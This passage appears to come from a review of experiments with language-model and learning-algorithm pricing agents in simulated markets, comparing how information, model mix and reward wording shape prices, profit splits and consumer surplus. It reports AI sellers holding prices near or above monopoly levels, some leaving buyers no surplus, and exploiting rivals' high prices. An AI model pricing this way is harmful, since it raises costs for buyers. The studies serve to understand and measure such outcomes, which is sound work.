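The results depended heavily on the information agents saw and only slightly on the form of their answers. The amount of history did not matter, since agents that saw only the last five periods of raw data, and picked from the listed prices, kept prices as high as those that saw 100. NashConv fell along with prices, from 0.14–0.18 in the high-price markets to below 0.03 in every market that combined summaries with hidden rival prices.

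Individual runs varied widely around these averages. When only the rival's price was hidden, the normalised price index ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, or prices from about 1.59 to 1.89. Every run with summaries alone ended below the range of the unmodified agents, so the effect of summaries is more dependable.

The agents' notes suggest an explanation. Agents that saw raw histories and rival prices discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes, for example by warning of a price war. Agents that saw summaries but not rival prices discussed the rival in 3% to 6% of their notes, and wrote instead about which of their own prices had sold well. Bichler and colleagues treat the notes with caution, since a model's stated reasons may not be the actual reasons for its price.

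### When an uneven market is good for buyers

Bichler and colleagues also tested the summary agent, a language model, against four standard learners (Exp3, BM-RM, PPO and UCB). Each pairing ran ten times for 2,000 periods in the winner-takes-all market. The summary agent took 71 to 72% of the profit by quickly finding prices just below those of the standard learners, which were still experimenting with high prices.

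The raw-history agent lost this kind of advantage against faster opponents. The coin betting algorithm, which uses the rival's price to calculate what each possible price would have earned, stayed one or two price steps below the language model and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods.

The table shows how evenly sellers split the profit and how much buyers kept. Jain's index is calculated here from the profit shares reported in the study. The last three rows each come from a single run, so they show what can happen but not how often.

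| Sellers in the winner-takes-all market | Market price | Buyers' share of surplus | Top seller's share of profit | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two raw-history agents | 0.322 | 15% | 59% | 0.97 |
| Summary agent against Exp3 | 0.142 | 84% | 72% | 0.84 |
| Four raw-history agents | 0.360 | 0% | 25% | 1.00 |
| Raw-history agent against two summary agents that cannot see rival prices | 0.112 | 95% | 100% | 0.33 |
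| Two GPT-5.6 Terra agents with reasoning, one given summaries | 0.335 | 10% | 96% | 0.54 |

Four raw-history agents split the profit equally and left buyers with nothing. In the fourth row, one seller took all the profit, but that profit was small, and buyers kept almost all the surplus. An uneven split does not always mean that buyers do well, since both buyers and the losing seller did badly in the last row. Jain's index cannot distinguish an uneven split caused by vigorous undercutting from one caused by a seller exploiting another's high price.

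### Who leads prices and who collects the profit

Lee tested whether using different models would make it harder for sellers to keep prices high. The test used the four-seller version of the reference market, which has a Nash price of 1.33 and a joint-monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers used the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran 11 combinations for 200 periods each, with 20 runs per combination, and measured the last 50 periods.

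The consumer-surplus index in the table is 0 at the joint-monopoly price and 1 at the Nash price, the reverse of the profit gain.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled | Consumer-surplus index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 | −0.11 |
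| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 | 0.94 |

Opening prices explain much of the pattern. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both prices are above the monopoly price, so these sellers began by cutting. They adjusted their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped, so the price they had reached by then tended to last. In four of the all-Gemini runs, prices settled at the opening level of 3.00, which was bad for both sellers and buyers.

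Mixing models did not lower prices in general. The average profit gain was 0.31 across the mixed markets and 0.40 across the single-model ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with one of each model was clearly less profitable for sellers than the single-model average. Markets with Gemini and either Claude or DeepSeek had a higher profit gain than the average of the two models' single-model markets, but neither these effects nor those of the other combinations remain significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

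GPT sellers usually kept prices from settling, whichever models they faced. Prices settled in only 11 of 100 runs with a GPT seller, compared with 102 of 120 without one. GPT sellers kept moving their prices a little towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals responded to each move.

In the markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek sellers earned more by slightly undercutting Gemini sellers, which kept their prices high. Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. This six-cent difference gave DeepSeek sellers a profit gain of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini sellers. The price gap lasted because Gemini sellers rarely retaliated. After period 30, they lowered their price only 22% of the time in the period after a rival undercut them.

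Lee found that when two models were paired, DeepSeek earned more than any of the others, Claude earned more than Gemini and GPT, and Gemini earned more than GPT. In the market with one agent of each model, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. An authority that held the price leader responsible would often be singling out a firm that had gained less than its followers.

DeepSeek sellers earned about 22% more than Gemini sellers on average, but Jain's index calculated from the two average profits is 0.99, where 1 means equal profits. The index barely reflects a difference that the owner of the Gemini seller would certainly notice over a year of trading.

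Bichler and colleagues saw a similar division of roles in a single run with two language models. In the last 100 periods, a raw-history agent always charged the maximum price of 0.36. The other agent, which read summaries but could see its rival's price, matched that price in two-thirds of the periods. In the rest, it charged one step less and won every buyer. It took 66% of the profit. Neither agent was told to lead or follow.

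### What changed the scores

An agent's price index can depend as much on its rivals as on the agent itself. In the reference market, Bichler and colleagues' raw-history agent had an average price index of 1.11 against a copy of itself, 0.36 against Exp3 and 0.04 against full-information regret matching, an algorithm that also learns from its rival's prices. These averages cover only three to five runs each, but they range from above the monopoly price to almost as low as the competitive price. A score from a market of identical agents is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave among different ones.

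The effect of hiding information from an agent also varies. In the single run where the summary-reading agent could see its rival's price, the market price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 periods, and buyers kept 2% of the surplus. When it could not, the price averaged 0.260 and buyers kept 39%. The price was still far above the competitive level because the agent learned from its own sales that high prices were safe. Among identical agents, the same restriction combined with summaries had brought prices close to the competitive level.

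Reward design is harder to assess, because none of these studies changed only the reward. Hazenberg and colleagues reward the weekly change in revenue, minus the penalty for large price moves. Over a long horizon, rewarding changes in revenue is equivalent to rewarding revenue itself. With their discount factor of 0.95, the discounted sum of future changes equals 0.05 times the discounted sum of future revenue, minus current revenue, which the agent can no longer affect. The penalty is not multiplied by 0.05, so it counts 20 times as much as it would if the reward were based on revenue itself. Even so, the agents' prices moved more than those of the rule-following sellers.

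For language models, the written goal is the closest thing to a reward. Bichler and colleagues gave different instructions to their summary agents with 25-period and 50-period updates. One was told to set prices that perform well, and the other to make long-run profit its top priority. Pairs of either type ended at the same average price, 0.113. Garra, however, found that a sentence about lower prices increasing sales made high prices much less common. The wording may matter less when the agent's information already leads it to compete, but the two summary agents also differed in how often they updated and how much history they saw.

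Researchers could fill a gap in the published tests by training the same agents in the same market twice, once on each seller's own profit and once on the sellers' average profit, and reporting prices and consumer surplus for both runs.
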